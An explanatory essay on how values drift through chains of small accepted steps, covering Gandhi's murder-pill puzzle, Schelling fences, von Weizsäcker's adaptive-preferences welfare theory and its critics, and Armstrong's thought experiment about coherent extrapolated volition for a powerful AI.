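Alexander suggests that a Gandhi who doesn't trust his own virtue could hand his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth pill. How much he should hand over depends on how his later self thinks. A myopic Gandhi at 95 compares the loss only with the payment for the next pill, so possessions worth $1 million to him would be enough. A foresighted Gandhi sees that he can lose them only once and could then take five more pills, down to 90, so the possessions would have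 to be worth $5 million to be sure of stopping him. The friend must also be willing to destroy the possessions, and must refuse if Gandhi at 95 asks for them back.

A plan that relies on the later self's goodwill is much weaker. One reader proposed that Gandhi commit to taking every pill and giving about $100 million to charity, which might save hundreds of thousands of lives even if he then murdered someone. Another replied that Gandhi at 1 would have no reason to honour the commitment. The people offering the pills could secure the donations by paying the charity directly, but no similar arrangement would limit the killing.

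### One more turn

People can come to disagree with their earlier selves without taking a pill. Alexander describes playing the computer game *Civilization* one evening when he has work the next day and wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight he decides to play for ten more minutes, since ten minutes' sleep makes no difference. He decides the same thing at 12:10, and he is still playing when the sun comes up.

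Alexander attributes this to hyperbolic discounting. Most people care less about a reward or cost the further off it is. A hyperbolic discounter's concern falls steeply over the first short delay and then levels off. In a common formula, something worth A when it happens is worth A/(1 + kD) at a delay of D, where k sets how steeply the value falls.

This example illustrates the effect with invented, exaggerated numbers. The delay is in minutes, and k is 1. Each ten-minute stretch of play gives 10 units of pleasure, which for simplicity all arrive at the start, and adds 1,000 units of misery at work at 8 a.m.

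| When he judges | Stretch of play | Pleasure, discounted | Misery, discounted | What he prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | from midnight | 0.04 | 1.4 | to stop |
| Midnight | from midnight | 10 | 2.1 | to play |
| Midnight | from 12:10 | 0.9 | 2.1 | to stop |
| 12:10 | from 12:10 | 10 | 2.1 | to play |

At midnight he sincerely intends to stop at 12:10, but at 12:10 he changes his mind. With these numbers, he goes to bed at 6:30 a.m., when the misery is close enough to outweigh another ten minutes of play. If his discounting were exponential, so that each minute of delay reduced the value by the same proportion, he would never change his mind in this way. As the hours passed, the weight he gave to the pleasure and to the misery would grow by the same factor, so whichever was greater at 8 p.m. would still be greater at midnight.

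The fence works by changing what he compares. Alexander suggests committing early in the evening to stop at midnight, then treating the decision as a choice between stopping at midnight and probably playing all night. In the example, all 39 stretches of play together are worth about 14 units at midnight, because most of the pleasure is hours away, while the misery comes to about 81. Playing all night isn't worth it even to a man who discounts this steeply. But he has to believe that if he plays past midnight, he won't stop at the next opportunity, and he has plenty of past evenings as evidence.

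Midnight has the advantage of being a round number. Someone who thinks about the problem only at 12:01 could try to commit to 12:10, but Alexander thinks the end of a turn would be a more natural place to stop. One of his readers uses a method that doesn't need an obvious stopping point. He sets an alarm for twenty minutes, and each time it goes off, if he still wants to continue, he resets it for half as long as before. He gets twenty minutes, then ten, then five, and so on, so the total can never exceed forty. Gandhi's slide would also be limited if the drop he tolerated at each step shrank in the same way. He reaches 0 only because he will accept another five-point drop however far he has already fallen.

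Alexander regards the two cases as nearly the same process, with time taking the place of the pill. One important difference is that the player later regrets playing on. At 8 p.m. he wants to stop at midnight, and when he is tired at work the next morning, he wishes he had. Only his selves in between disagree, each for only a few minutes. Gandhi at 0 has no regrets and wouldn't have wanted his earlier self to bind him with an oath.

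### The small religions

Alexander also describes a chain of steps that reduces the number of people left to resist without changing anyone's values. In his imaginary country, 49 per cent of people are atheists who hate religion, and the rest belong to fifty-one small religions with 1 per cent each. The government proposes to ban the Taoists. The Zoroastrians have never liked the Taoists, so they go along with the ban, and later with bans on the Sikhs and the Jains.

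Suppose that members of a banned religion lose their vote. The religious begin with a majority of 51 to 49 over the atheists. After three bans they are down to 48, and the atheists can ban the remaining religions without any help.

Zoroastrians who could count perfectly would still have let two of the bans pass, those on the Taoists and the Sikhs. That leaves forty-nine religions, just enough to tie the next vote, and a tied proposal fails. All forty-nine would vote against another ban because they could see that it would leave too few of them to block the rest, so they would all survive.

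One of Alexander's readers gives a grimmer example. A group ranks its members from least to most radical and votes repeatedly on whether to kill the most radical one left. Each member wants to be rid of anyone more radical, but not if it means dying themselves. If three people are left, the two moderates kill the third, because after that neither can win a majority against the other. If four are left, the third most moderate knows he would be next, so he votes to spare the fourth, and the vote is tied. The killing stops whenever the number of survivors is a power of two, so a group of a hundred would stop at 64.

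These stopping points need no oath or discussion, but they are fragile. If the Zoroastrians miscount by a single religion, or one ally stays home on the day of the vote, they lose everything. Refusing the first ban is safer. Alexander recommends that all fifty-one religions form a coalition to defend one another's right to exist. Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin (2017), in *Political Economy of Redistribution*, find a similar protection in a model of wealth. In the model, people with no formal power to block a redistribution combine to prevent it, because they expect that taking wealth from others like them will ultimately hurt them too.

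Real societies don't divide into fifty-one groups that could send delegates to a meeting, so Alexander argues that people have to rely on a line everyone can see. He thinks the most defensible line is to protect everyone's freedom, regardless of whether they deserve it. But he also gives evidence against applying this too strictly. Parts of Europe had banned Holocaust denial for years, apparently without making anyone else feel threatened, and he suggests that tradition had turned such exceptions into Schelling points. Several readers disputed that example, and settling whether laws really slide this way would take evidence about lawmaking.

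### What a fence protects

*Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* (2019) recommends fences for values that are hard to measure or take a long time to show results. One of its examples is a parent who always stops work in time to collect the children, even on days when finishing the work seems more valuable and someone else could pick them up. The parent is building a habit of family dinners that needs to be strong enough to last through the children's teenage years.

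A commenter on that post objected that a fence protects the position that current values endorse, not the values themselves, so it "hurts people with future changed values without preventing the change in values." Suppose the head teacher had promised in her first year never to teach fewer than ten lessons a week. Her interests could still have moved towards management, and the promise would then have obliged her to teach ten lessons a week when she no longer cared about teaching.

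Another participant replied that people cultivate values through repeated action, so keeping to a fence strengthens the value behind it and ignoring the fence weakens it. The objector agreed that this happens to some extent, but thought coercion was the larger effect wherever someone needs discipline to stay behind the fence. The objector also made an exception for cases where preventing a change of values matters much more than sparing a later self the burden.

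Part of this objection doesn't apply to Gandhi's fence. His values change only when he takes a pill, so he can stop the change by stopping the pills. But the fence still has a drawback for Gandhi at 95 percent. He would like another $5 million and doesn't much mind what he would have to become to get it, but his earlier self, with whom he no longer fully agrees, has forbidden it.

Most readers will feel that this is worthwhile, because they think murder is wrong whatever Gandhi comes to think of it. In the second case in erratio's post, readers' own views no longer favor keeping the starting values. Charlie is deeply depressed and certain that life is meaningless. He refuses a pill that would cure him permanently and without side effects, because he doesn't want his future self to believe something he now considers false. His reason has the same form as Gandhi's, yet most people would want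 him to take the pill. If he could recover in a hundred small doses, a fence at 95 would leave him almost as depressed as he was at the start.

A more flexible fence would let people move it after careful thought, but not on impulse. *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* proposes such a rule: people may not break a rule, but they may replace it after checking that they prefer the new rule's results. This would suit the player, who could let himself change his bedtime only in the afternoon. It would not stop Gandhi for long, because at 95 he can think calmly and carefully and still prefer 90. It might let Charlie move his fence, if the first few doses left him well enough to want the rest.

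## An economic model in which the end of the chain counts as better

People who side with Gandhi's refusal but not with Charlie's are judging by their own values, which economists usually try not to do. Economists measure how well an economy works by how far it satisfies the preferences of the people in it. This is a problem if the economy also shapes those preferences. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, likens it to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He argues that the rod is still useful to someone who knows how its length changes. If preferences change in a certain regular way, the end of a chain can count as better than its start, even for a person who would have refused to go there directly.

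Von Weizsäcker published a first version of the theory in 1971, for a world with only two goods. According to his paper *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), nobody followed it up because many theorists believed the result would not extend to more goods. He later extended it himself, and in 2024 he set out the whole theory in an open-access book, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*.

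### Tastes that follow consumption

In this theory, a basket is a list of how much a person consumes of each good. The preferences that basket x induces are the stable ones she ends up with if she keeps consuming x. In the simplest version, the "classroom model", preferences settle after exactly one period, so today's preferences are the ones that yesterday's basket induced. Below, "at x" means "by the preferences that x induces".

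Her preferences are adaptive if, for any two baskets x and y, whenever she prefers y to x at x, she also prefers y to x at y. The same must hold for "likes at least as much". Von Weizsäcker's example is someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris and, once he has moved there, prefers it all the more. The definition also allows a Berliner to prefer Berlin and a Parisian to prefer Paris, and it covers people whose preferences never change.

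It excludes the holidaymaker who prefers the mountains when she is at the seaside and the seaside when she is in the mountains. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences "anti-adaptive". Each move between the two seems to her an improvement, so a travel agent could use her as a money pump by selling her one trip after another.

An improvement sequence is a stepwise acceptable chain of baskets in which the consumer judges each step by the preferences her current basket induces. A sequence is circular if it returns to its first basket, as the holidaymaker's does.

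### Two steps accepted and one jump refused

We can measure the position of the teacher who became a head by the number of days a week she spends managing instead of teaching. Once she is used to a position, moving d days further is worth 3d − 2d² to her, compared with staying. The first term could represent how well paid and interesting the new work is, and the second how strange it is, which grows faster than the distance moved.

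| Days she is used to | Move she considers | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | to 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 1 | to 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 0 | to 2 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| 2 | back to 0 | −6 − 8 = −14 |

She accepts one day of managing and then a second, but at the start she would have refused two days at once. If she could choose the size of her steps, she would add three-quarters of a day at a time, because d = ¾ maximizes 3d − 2d². She would refuse any step of a day and a half or more.

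Her preferences are adaptive, meaning that she still prefers after a move what she preferred before it. Once she has moved forward by d days, going back is worth −3d − 2d², which is always negative. She therefore never goes back, so her chain can't be circular.

A different way of scoring her options makes the reason easier to see. Each position gets three points per day of managing, minus twice the square of its distance from the position she is used to. This ranks her options exactly as before. When she is used to 0, staying there scores 0 and one day of managing scores 1. After she gets used to one day, the penalty disappears and the same position scores 3. Moving to two days then scores 4, which rises to 6 once she gets used to it. The score rises when she moves, because she prefers the new position, and again when she adapts to it. It therefore never returns to the 0 it started at, and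 she never returns to her starting position.

Von Weizsäcker gives this argument in a general form. If a single scale can measure a person's utility under all her different tastes, and each basket scores highest under the tastes it induces, then no improvement sequence is circular. But economists distrust such scales, because a person's choices show only how she ranks her options, not whether she gets more out of managing now than she once got out of teaching. He therefore wanted a proof that uses only rankings.

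### Improvements that go round in a circle

One of his examples, with three options, shows that adaptive preferences are not enough for such a proof. Each row gives the ranking that one option induces.

| Option she is used to | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

At A she prefers B, so she moves to B, and once there she still prefers B to A. She then moves to C, which she prefers to B both before and after the move. At C she prefers A, so she moves back to A, where she still prefers A to C. Her preferences are adaptive by the exact definition, and she regrets none of the moves, but after three improvements she is back at A.

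Von Weizsäcker's Theorem 1 shows that improvement sequences are non-circular if preferences are adaptive and also meet three other conditions.

- **Continuity.** If she prefers y to x, she still does after any small enough change in the baskets or in her tastes.
- **Non-satiation.** Whatever her tastes, she prefers a basket with more of every good.
- **Regularity.** An indifference curve joins baskets that she likes equally. With two goods, if two different tastes each have a curve through the same basket, the curves either coincide or meet only there. Von Weizsäcker calls this "single crossing" in the book.

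To see how the conditions prevent the circle, suppose that A, B and C are baskets of bread and wine, and that her ranking of each pair depends on which basket she is at. At A and at B, for example, she prefers B to A, but at C she prefers A to B. By non-satiation, she would always prefer a basket with more of both goods, so in each pair one basket must have more bread and the other more wine.

Regularity in effect means that her three tastes can be lined up from least to most fond of wine. If one taste ranks the basket with more wine higher, so does any taste further along the line. So whenever two tastes rank a pair the same way and the third ranks it the opposite way, the third must be at one end of the line. But the taste induced by C differs from the other two on A and B, the taste induced by A differs on B and C, and the taste induced by B differs on A and C. All three would have to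 be at an end, which is impossible because a line has only two ends.

Non-satiation also means that the teacher's 0, 1 and 2 must stand for different mixes, such as different ways of dividing a week between teaching and managing. If they were amounts of a single good, such as loaves of bread, being used to none could not lead her to turn down two.

With three or more goods, von Weizsäcker adds an assumption about detours. If she can get from x to z through y, with each step an improvement, then she can also get there through some mixture of x and z. He thinks this suits people who resist change, since the mixture is more similar to x and z than y is. The assumption rules out a circle from A to B to C and back to A. If she could get from A to C through B, she could also get there through a mixture of A and C. Stepping from C back to A would then complete a circle involving only two baskets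 and their mixtures, which the two-good theorem forbids.

The assumption is plausible for food and drink but less so for values. A pacifist might become willing to fight only after working as a medic in a war, and no mixture of fighting and refusing to fight would have taught him what that job did. Von Weizsäcker could not simply drop the assumption, because he also proves a partial converse. Given continuity, non-satiation and settled long-run buying habits, non-circularity implies that a route of this kind is always available. So in his model, if even one detour is essential, some improvement sequence is circular.

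The classroom model in the 2013 paper also differs from real life, where tastes change continuously. To rule out circles when tastes change this way, von Weizsäcker also assumes that living with the same basket never makes it seem worse.

### A fixed ranking behind the changing tastes

Theorem 2 goes in the other direction, from non-circular improvement sequences to adaptive preferences. It also assumes continuity and non-satiation, and that a person with a fixed income and fixed prices always ends up buying the same basket, whatever her initial tastes. Von Weizsäcker proves that there is then a function V that ranks all baskets and does not depend on her history. V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y.

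For the teacher, V ranks positions by the number of days spent managing. It records which positions she could reach by steps she would accept, not how satisfied she would be there, although it looks like an ordinary utility function.

Economists can work out V by observing what people buy after their tastes have settled. Suppose someone drinks equal amounts of coffee and tea when they cost the same, and then the price of coffee falls to a quarter of the price of tea. With the demand function from one of von Weizsäcker's examples and simple values for its constants, she first switches to two coffees for every tea. As she gets used to this, the ratio rises to 2.8, then 3.4, and finally settles at 4. An economist could infer from many such observations that her V ranks baskets by the amount of coffee multiplied by the amount of tea, without having to decide whether her old or new tastes were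 the right ones.

### The Improvement Axiom

V shows what can be reached from where, but that alone does not make the end of a chain better than its start. To show that the end is better, von Weizsäcker relies on what he calls the Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, a person prefers beginning an improvement sequence to keeping her present basket for good, provided she expects no such sequence to bring her back to that basket.

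This is the only place he compares lives lived with different tastes. Other economists have made such comparisons using meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have. He objects that if these are fixed, the theory again assumes fixed preferences. He considers his own axiom a weak assumption, because people generally want improvements even when they know their wants will change as a result.

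The axiom is a stronger assumption when people know where the path leads. Suppose the teacher at 0 knows that if she takes on one day of managing, she will soon take on a second and stay there. By her present values, she would gain 1 for a while and then lose 2 for good. A foresighted chooser would refuse the first day, but the axiom implies that she accepts it. In effect, it assumes that she trusts her later self's judgement over her present judgement. Von Weizsäcker observes that people are poor at forecasting their own preferences, and the axiom is easy to believe of a teacher who doesn't know where a term of timetabling will lead.

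It is hard to believe that the end of the chain is better in the case of Gandhi, who knows exactly what the pills do. His preferences are also adaptive, because at each step he prefers having less reluctance to murder and an extra million dollars, both before and after taking the pill. A ranking by improvement sequences would therefore put the murderer with $100 million at the top.

Von Weizsäcker could reply that his theory covers only choices people have a right to make, and that each person's rights must be compatible with everyone else's, so murder is not among the options. But this restriction protects Gandhi's victims, not his values. If the pills gradually took away his love of music instead, he would have the right to take all of them, and the ranking would again put the last Gandhi above the first.

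### Vanberg's objections

The economist Christoph Vanberg criticised the theory in a 2014 comment, *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*. He points out that the axiom introduces a new kind of preference. Elsewhere in the theory, people compare baskets at a single moment, but here they compare whole paths through time. If people can choose between paths, he sees no clear reason for economists to rank the baskets.

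He also doubts that the axiom is true of addiction. Someone who learns to play the piano acquires a taste she is glad to have, and she would probably have agreed to the whole process in advance. Alcohol and tobacco change tastes in a similar way, since the more people consume, the more they want. Adaptive preferences describe these habits well, but few people would choose in advance to acquire them.

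Vanberg's most serious objection concerns coercion. Von Weizsäcker had written that, in a sense, "z may be considered 'better' than x" even if a person at x would refuse to jump straight to z. Vanberg notices that this combines the person's judgment that the jump is no improvement with an outside economist's judgment that z is better. If the economist is right, the person is mistaken about her own interests, and a government might feel entitled to impose the jump, as a parent might force a child to play the piano. This fits badly with von Weizsäcker's own view that a free person's choice is legitimate simply because she made it.

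The economist Viktor Vanberg distinguishes utility individualism from choice individualism. Under utility individualism, policies are judged by how well they serve people's true interests, so economists need to know whether x or z is truly better. Choice individualism requires only that people decide for themselves, so economists don't need a single correct ranking, and it does not matter whether preferences are adaptive.

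The objection is sound against anyone who uses the ranking to justify force. The teacher would end up managing two days a week either way, but in one case she agrees to each step and in the other she is forced despite her refusal, and V does not distinguish between them. However, choice individualism also has a difficulty. Suppose the head of the school wants a new deputy and knows that the teacher would refuse the job. He offers her one day of managing, waits until she is used to it, and then offers another. She makes every decision herself, so a choice individualist has little to object to, although the head has led her into a role she had good reason to think she would never take.

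Von Weizsäcker approves of some people who plan for changing tastes in this way, such as entrepreneurs who launch products that most people would have voted against, expecting customers to like them once they have them. His example is Steve Jobs at Apple. Customers can still decline to buy, so no one has forced them, but only the entrepreneur has foreseen that their tastes will change.

Vanberg also questions the evidence that preferences are adaptive. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, argues that institutions could not be stable and legitimate without adaptive preferences. Vanberg replies that institutions change all the time, and that even if anti-adaptive preferences would produce chaos, this does not prove that people have adaptive ones, since a third theory might explain the stability that exists. He still accepts that the idea of adaptive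 preferences captures important features of human psychology, such as the tendency to value what one has chosen before.

### When the end depends on the start

Theorem 2 assumes that a person with a given income ends up in the same place wherever she starts. Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that this is often false, and national health systems are one of his examples. He believes that the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of paying for health care, and that none would vote to adopt another country's. He suspects that V gives the three systems different ranks, in which case two of the countries could improve on what they have. But small changes would seem worse to them, so they keep their current systems.

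A person can get stuck in the same way. She settles at basket A, although V ranks another basket she can afford, B, more highly. A chain of acceptable steps leads from A to B, but its early steps cost more than her income. She would need to borrow to make the unfamiliar baskets attractive enough, and could repay the loan later by stopping at a basket slightly cheaper than B. People rarely know such a route exists, so they treat A as the best they can do.

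Von Weizsäcker thinks a smoker may be at a point like A. Quitting could be a path of improvement that he lacks the willpower to follow without outside help. If cigarette advertising put him there, von Weizsäcker regards the advertising as illegitimate. The general test he proposes is whether an advertisement keeps people at a worse resting point when they would otherwise have settled at a better one.

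This only partly answers Vanberg's point about addiction. The theory can rank smoking below not smoking if an advertisement changed the smoker's tastes before he chose anything. But suppose he started by accepting cigarettes from friends, he preferred each additional cigarette to going without, and his tastes changed only through smoking. He has then followed an improvement sequence, so V must rank smoking above not smoking. Because V allows no circles, no series of steps he would accept can lead him back. Someone who thinks this smoker has harmed himself needs a standard other than V.

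### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" before von Weizsäcker did, to describe a kind of resignation. People who cannot have something often stop wanting it and become content without it, like the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Von Weizsäcker calls the two meanings closely related. In both, people value what they have more highly than they would if they had something else. But Elster worries that such preferences are a poor guide to how well people are doing, while von Weizsäcker thinks they make it possible to judge how well people are doing.

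His theory does not treat every contented person as well off. Suppose a factory closes and a cabinetmaker has to take a job packing boxes. After a few years he says he never cared much for carpentry. He now approves of his situation, but he did not reach it by an improvement sequence, because he did not prefer the packing job when he lost the old one. V can still rank his old work higher. It can also rank schooling above no schooling for a girl who says she doesn't want to go to school, if a series of steps she would accept leads to schooling.

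V is hard to determine. An economist infers it from what people choose at many different prices after their tastes have settled. If no girl in the village has ever been able to attend school, the economist has no observations of what a girl there would come to want if she did. The ranking is then least informative about people like these girls, who were Elster's main concern.

### Weighing one self against another

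The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), suggests a different way to choose when values will change. He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group making a joint decision. Each self values the possible outcomes in its own way, and the person should choose by a weighted average of these values. Because past selves count, the head teacher might still owe something to the young woman who loved the classroom.

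Suppose that at her first choice she can either stay at 0 or move permanently to two days of managing. On the scale that gives three points a day and subtracts a penalty for strangeness, her present self scores the move at −2, and her future self, who is used to it, scores it at 6. Both selves give staying a score of 0. With equal weights, the move averages 2, so she should make it. She should stay only if her present self has more than three-quarters of the weight. Under the Improvement Axiom, she should set out on the path in either case.

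Pettigrew's approach therefore lets her starting values influence the decision without settling it. A person who feels little connection to the self she would become can give that self less weight. But averaging requires the common scale that von Weizsäcker was trying to do without, and neither self's choices would show which scale is correct. If a point for the future self is worth only half as much as a point for the present one, the future self's 6 becomes 3, and the present self needs only three-fifths of the weight to keep her in the classroom.

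## Stuart Armstrong's chain of moral self-improvement

Pettigrew's method gives present and future selves a say in the same decision. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that a very powerful AI should follow the wishes of selves who may never exist. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then do it. "Coherent" refers mainly to combining many people's wishes, but writers also speak of one person's CEV.

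Knowing more can correct an ordinary mistake, such as wanting the yellow box because one wrongly believes it holds chocolates. Becoming the person one wishes to be is less straightforward, because that person may wish to be someone else again. Armstrong (2013) traces this idea through seven versions of himself in *Mahatma Armstrong*.

### Seven versions of one man

| Version | What moves him | What he does about it |
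|---|---|---|
| Armstrong 1 | He wants to be more altruistic | Values other people more |
| Armstrong 2 | He wants to be more altruistic still | Becomes perfectly altruistic towards people and cares more about animals |
| Armstrong 3 | He wonders why humans should matter more than animals | Cares equally about all sentient creatures |
| Armstrong 4 | Sentience has no clear definition and seems arbitrary | Extends his concern to all living things |
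| Armstrong 5 | Viruses blur the line between living and non-living things | Values everything worthwhile, including art and beauty |
| Armstrong 6 | Anything might be beautiful to the right beholder | Values everything |
| Armstrong 7 | Animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks | Sets out to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis |

Gandhi takes the murder pills for money, but Armstrong changes himself in the name of ideals he already holds. Each version of him approves of the next, yet Armstrong 7 horrifies Armstrong 1. Armstrong 4 and Armstrong 5 reason as in the sorites paradox, concluding that a boundary shouldn't count because it has no sharp edge. One of Armstrong's readers replied that a boundary can be unclear and still matter. Living things aren't all equally sentient, and a cleverer Armstrong 4 would try to work out how much each creature should count.

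Armstrong claims only that such drift is possible, and that he would therefore want his initial values to prevail in any large conflict. He thinks the chain could equally end with him caring about nothing, or with negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. One reader argued that someone who valued everything would confine life to its home planet instead of destroying it, because the information in genes would take billions of years to evolve again. Armstrong told the reader to substitute another example of drift if this one didn't work.

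Armstrong expects the objection that Armstrong 7's values deserve respect because they lie at the end of a path that Armstrong 1 would want to follow. He answers that now he knows where the path goes, he must change it. Torture could make him accept any values at all, so he doesn't think values deserve respect just because they developed from his. The comparison with torture is a little unfair, since Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and nobody wants to be tortured, though Armstrong 1 chose only the first step and his later selves approved the others. He might trust the person he wants to be to do the right things, but he doesn't trust that person's judgement about who to become next.

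Even with this foresight, he isn't sure what to give up. He could stop trying to be more altruistic, leave his own motives alone, or avoid learning more, but he is reluctant to do any of these.

### Where the chain goes wrong

In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky imagined showing the chain to a young AI as an example of how CEV shouldn't work. The AI notes the example, then asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. In another reader's continuation of the scene, the man admits he isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI then asks him for a general rule to tell which upgrades are safe.

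The same reader saw a connection with Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system capable of arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that acts only on proofs would therefore have trouble approving a successor that reasons the same way. Armstrong 1 has similar trouble vouching for the judgement of Armstrong 2.

Some readers blamed the first step. One argued that "more altruism" sounds like something a person ought to say but doesn't specify one direction of change, and that getting the first few steps right without knowing what one was doing would be a remarkable coincidence. Armstrong explained that he meant acting more often on his altruistic desires, and feeling more strongly about whatever he intellectually judges to be valuable. The second part leaves the aim open-ended, because he could judge anything to be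 valuable, and Armstrong 6 ends up valuing everything.

A reader who looked up "altruism" found it defined as concern for the welfare of others, and concluded that the chain switches between two meanings of caring more. Armstrong first wants to feel more concern for others, and later keeps expanding who or what counts as an other. That should depend on the purpose of the concern. If the purpose is to increase pleasure and prevent pain, people and higher animals count, but viruses, plants and rocks do not. On this account, the chain breaks when Armstrong 4 extends his concern to all living things.

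Someone else picked the last step, because the earlier ones at least seemed to have reasons behind them. But Armstrong 7 is only acting on the values Armstrong 6 gave him, and a rule against destroying all life wouldn't change those values.

The second meaning of caring more comes closest to giving Yudkowsky's AI a usable rule, which would be to extend concern only to things that have a welfare. But this rule would miss other chains. Suppose a man decides that suffering should count for a little more against happiness, and each later version of him adds a little more weight. He never cares about anything that cannot suffer, but he could end up wanting to end all life painlessly so that nobody suffers again.

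CEV would also make the later versions more intelligent, and one reader hoped that this would keep their values from drifting. Armstrong 5's plan to value all worthwhile things amounts to valuing all valuable things, which is circular. If Armstrong 1 can see that, a more intelligent Armstrong 5 should see it too. Greater intelligence would probably prevent errors like this one, but it would help less with the man who keeps giving suffering more weight, because he need not make any logical error.

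### The veto, the debate and the cap

If nobody can write the rule, the AI could consult Armstrong 1 instead. One reader proposed that the AI treat a change of values like any other action and judge it by the person's current values. Before creating Armstrong 2, it would predict all the later changes, and it would not start if Armstrong 1 objected to the result. This veto would make Armstrong 1 a foresighted chooser. The same reader recognized that it would also let a profoundly racist man reject any version of himself without the racism, even one who had simply learned more and had fewer biases.

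Another reader pictured a white man in the eighteenth century who opposes rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. He might have accepted the first change if he hadn't foreseen the second, in which case foresight makes him a greater obstacle to moral progress. This reader thought Armstrong 1 should have no vote on the final result until he has gone through all the arguments, since he may not know what his own values imply. The reader was still virtually certain that something had gone wrong in the seven stages, but based this on the reasoning at each stage rather than on where they ended.

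A shocking conclusion isn't always a sign of bad reasoning. Another participant cited proofs in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, that every theory must violate at least one highly intuitive requirement. A third illustrated the point with children who foresee that as adults they will care more about work and less about play, and so look for a safe solution to the problem of growing up. Armstrong took the children's side more seriously than the commenter expected, saying that he and his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had considered whether it would be moral, or even required, to allow beings with adult intelligence and children's preferences.

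The second test is a simulated debate between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7. If Armstrong 7 eventually convinces Armstrong 1, the AI acts on Armstrong 7's values, whatever the real Armstrong thinks of them now. If Armstrong 1 would accept Armstrong 4's values but not Armstrong 7's, the extrapolation stops at the last version whose values he can be persuaded to accept. Unlike the eighteenth-century man, Armstrong 1 hears the arguments before he decides.

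But a bad argument can also persuade people. Another reader asked how the AI would rule out hypnosis, and suggested that people in Armstrong 7's society might consider it an ethical and efficient way to communicate with lesser beings. The proposer replied that neither side could use any method that the other would regard as brainwashing if it knew all the facts. Someone else answered that the AI would then have to know which facts are morally relevant, and that an AI that knew this wouldn't need CEV. The proposer finally let each side have the facts it considers relevant, and accepted that some racists might never be convinced.

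The reader who described the veto preferred a compromise that allows only two or three steps between a person and his extrapolated self. Two steps take Armstrong 1 to Armstrong 3, who is perfectly altruistic towards people and cares more about animals. Three take him to Armstrong 4, who cares equally about every sentient creature, which is still well before he worries about rocks. However, the proposal lets the extrapolated self change the limit later. Armstrong 4 already wants to go further, so he would raise it for the same reason that Gandhi at 95 moves his line to 90. A permanent cap would hold, but it would limit the number of steps and not their size, so it would allow one enormous change and forbid a long series of small improvements.

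The veto might distinguish Armstrong's case from the eighteenth-century man's if the AI applied the test for the head teacher's early refusal, giving the first self the last self's knowledge without changing his preferences. If the man opposed women's rights because of false beliefs about women, he would then withdraw his objection. Armstrong 1 could learn everything about viruses and rocks and still refuse to become Armstrong 7. But the veto would still protect the values of a racist whose contempt didn't depend on any belief.

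### When many starting points lead to few endings

Armstrong also suggested looking at the attractors of the extrapolation process, the states it settles into. Page's second urn, which always returns to half maroon and half brown, has a single attractor. Armstrong argued that if CEV has only a few attractors, the process determines the outcome more than the initial values do.

Armstrong gave the example of ten trillion moral starting points and a thousand attractors. Picking out one starting point takes about 43 yes-or-no questions, because 2⁴³ is roughly nine trillion. Knowing which attractor a person reached would answer only about ten of them, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. Most of the differences between people's starting values would have had no effect on where they ended up.

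One reader replied that a small set of attractors might mean that objective morality exists. People who start with different guesses about 17 × 24 will all get 408 if they calculate correctly, and nobody minds giving up a wrong guess.

Armstrong answered that if there were a thousand attractors, the process would clearly be flawed and moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, would certainly be wrong. Other readers were less sure. One noted that most optimisation processes have far fewer acceptable endings than starting points, and another thought morality might allow more than one right answer. A realist could also say that there is a single moral truth and this process usually misses it.

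Changing the process to see whether the attractors move would therefore be more informative than counting them. If people reach the same few attractors whether they reflect alone or argue in groups, and whichever books they read first, the attractors probably don't depend on any one of these methods. If a small change in the method leads people to different attractors, Armstrong's worry is justified.

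### Which better self to believe

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the theory of value behind proposals like CEV, which holds that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had treated this theory as something like his best guess, partly because it explains how people can be wrong about what they should value, but he finds it hard to say which idealised version counts.

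He imagines a "galaxy Joe", a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and it probably isn't conscious. The present Joe is drawn to a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing that world would be a terrible mistake but can't explain why, because the present Joe's brain can't represent the concepts. The debate test doesn't help him here, because he would have to either trust a conclusion he can't follow or reject it without understanding it.

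Full information may not produce a single galaxy Joe. Carlsmith supposes that a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Altruists who read it will think they have seen through their old values, while those who haven't read it will think of it as brainwashing. The facts don't determine which of them is right, so someone has to decide whether the idealised self reads the book. The order of reading could matter too, even if every version of the idealised self eventually reads everything.

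The person's own current views could decide the procedure instead. But people often have conflicting views about how they would like to change, and this approach would make those views immune from correction. It also gives desires about desires an authority that Carlsmith finds hard to justify. Armstrong's wish to be more altruistic is one such desire, and it takes priority over his other desires at every stage. One of Armstrong's readers preferred reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts both kinds of desire until they fit together. Attachment to family, for example, could then count against the wish to care equally about all sentient creatures. The reader thought this would change a person much less, though it might still lead many people to the same few outcomes.

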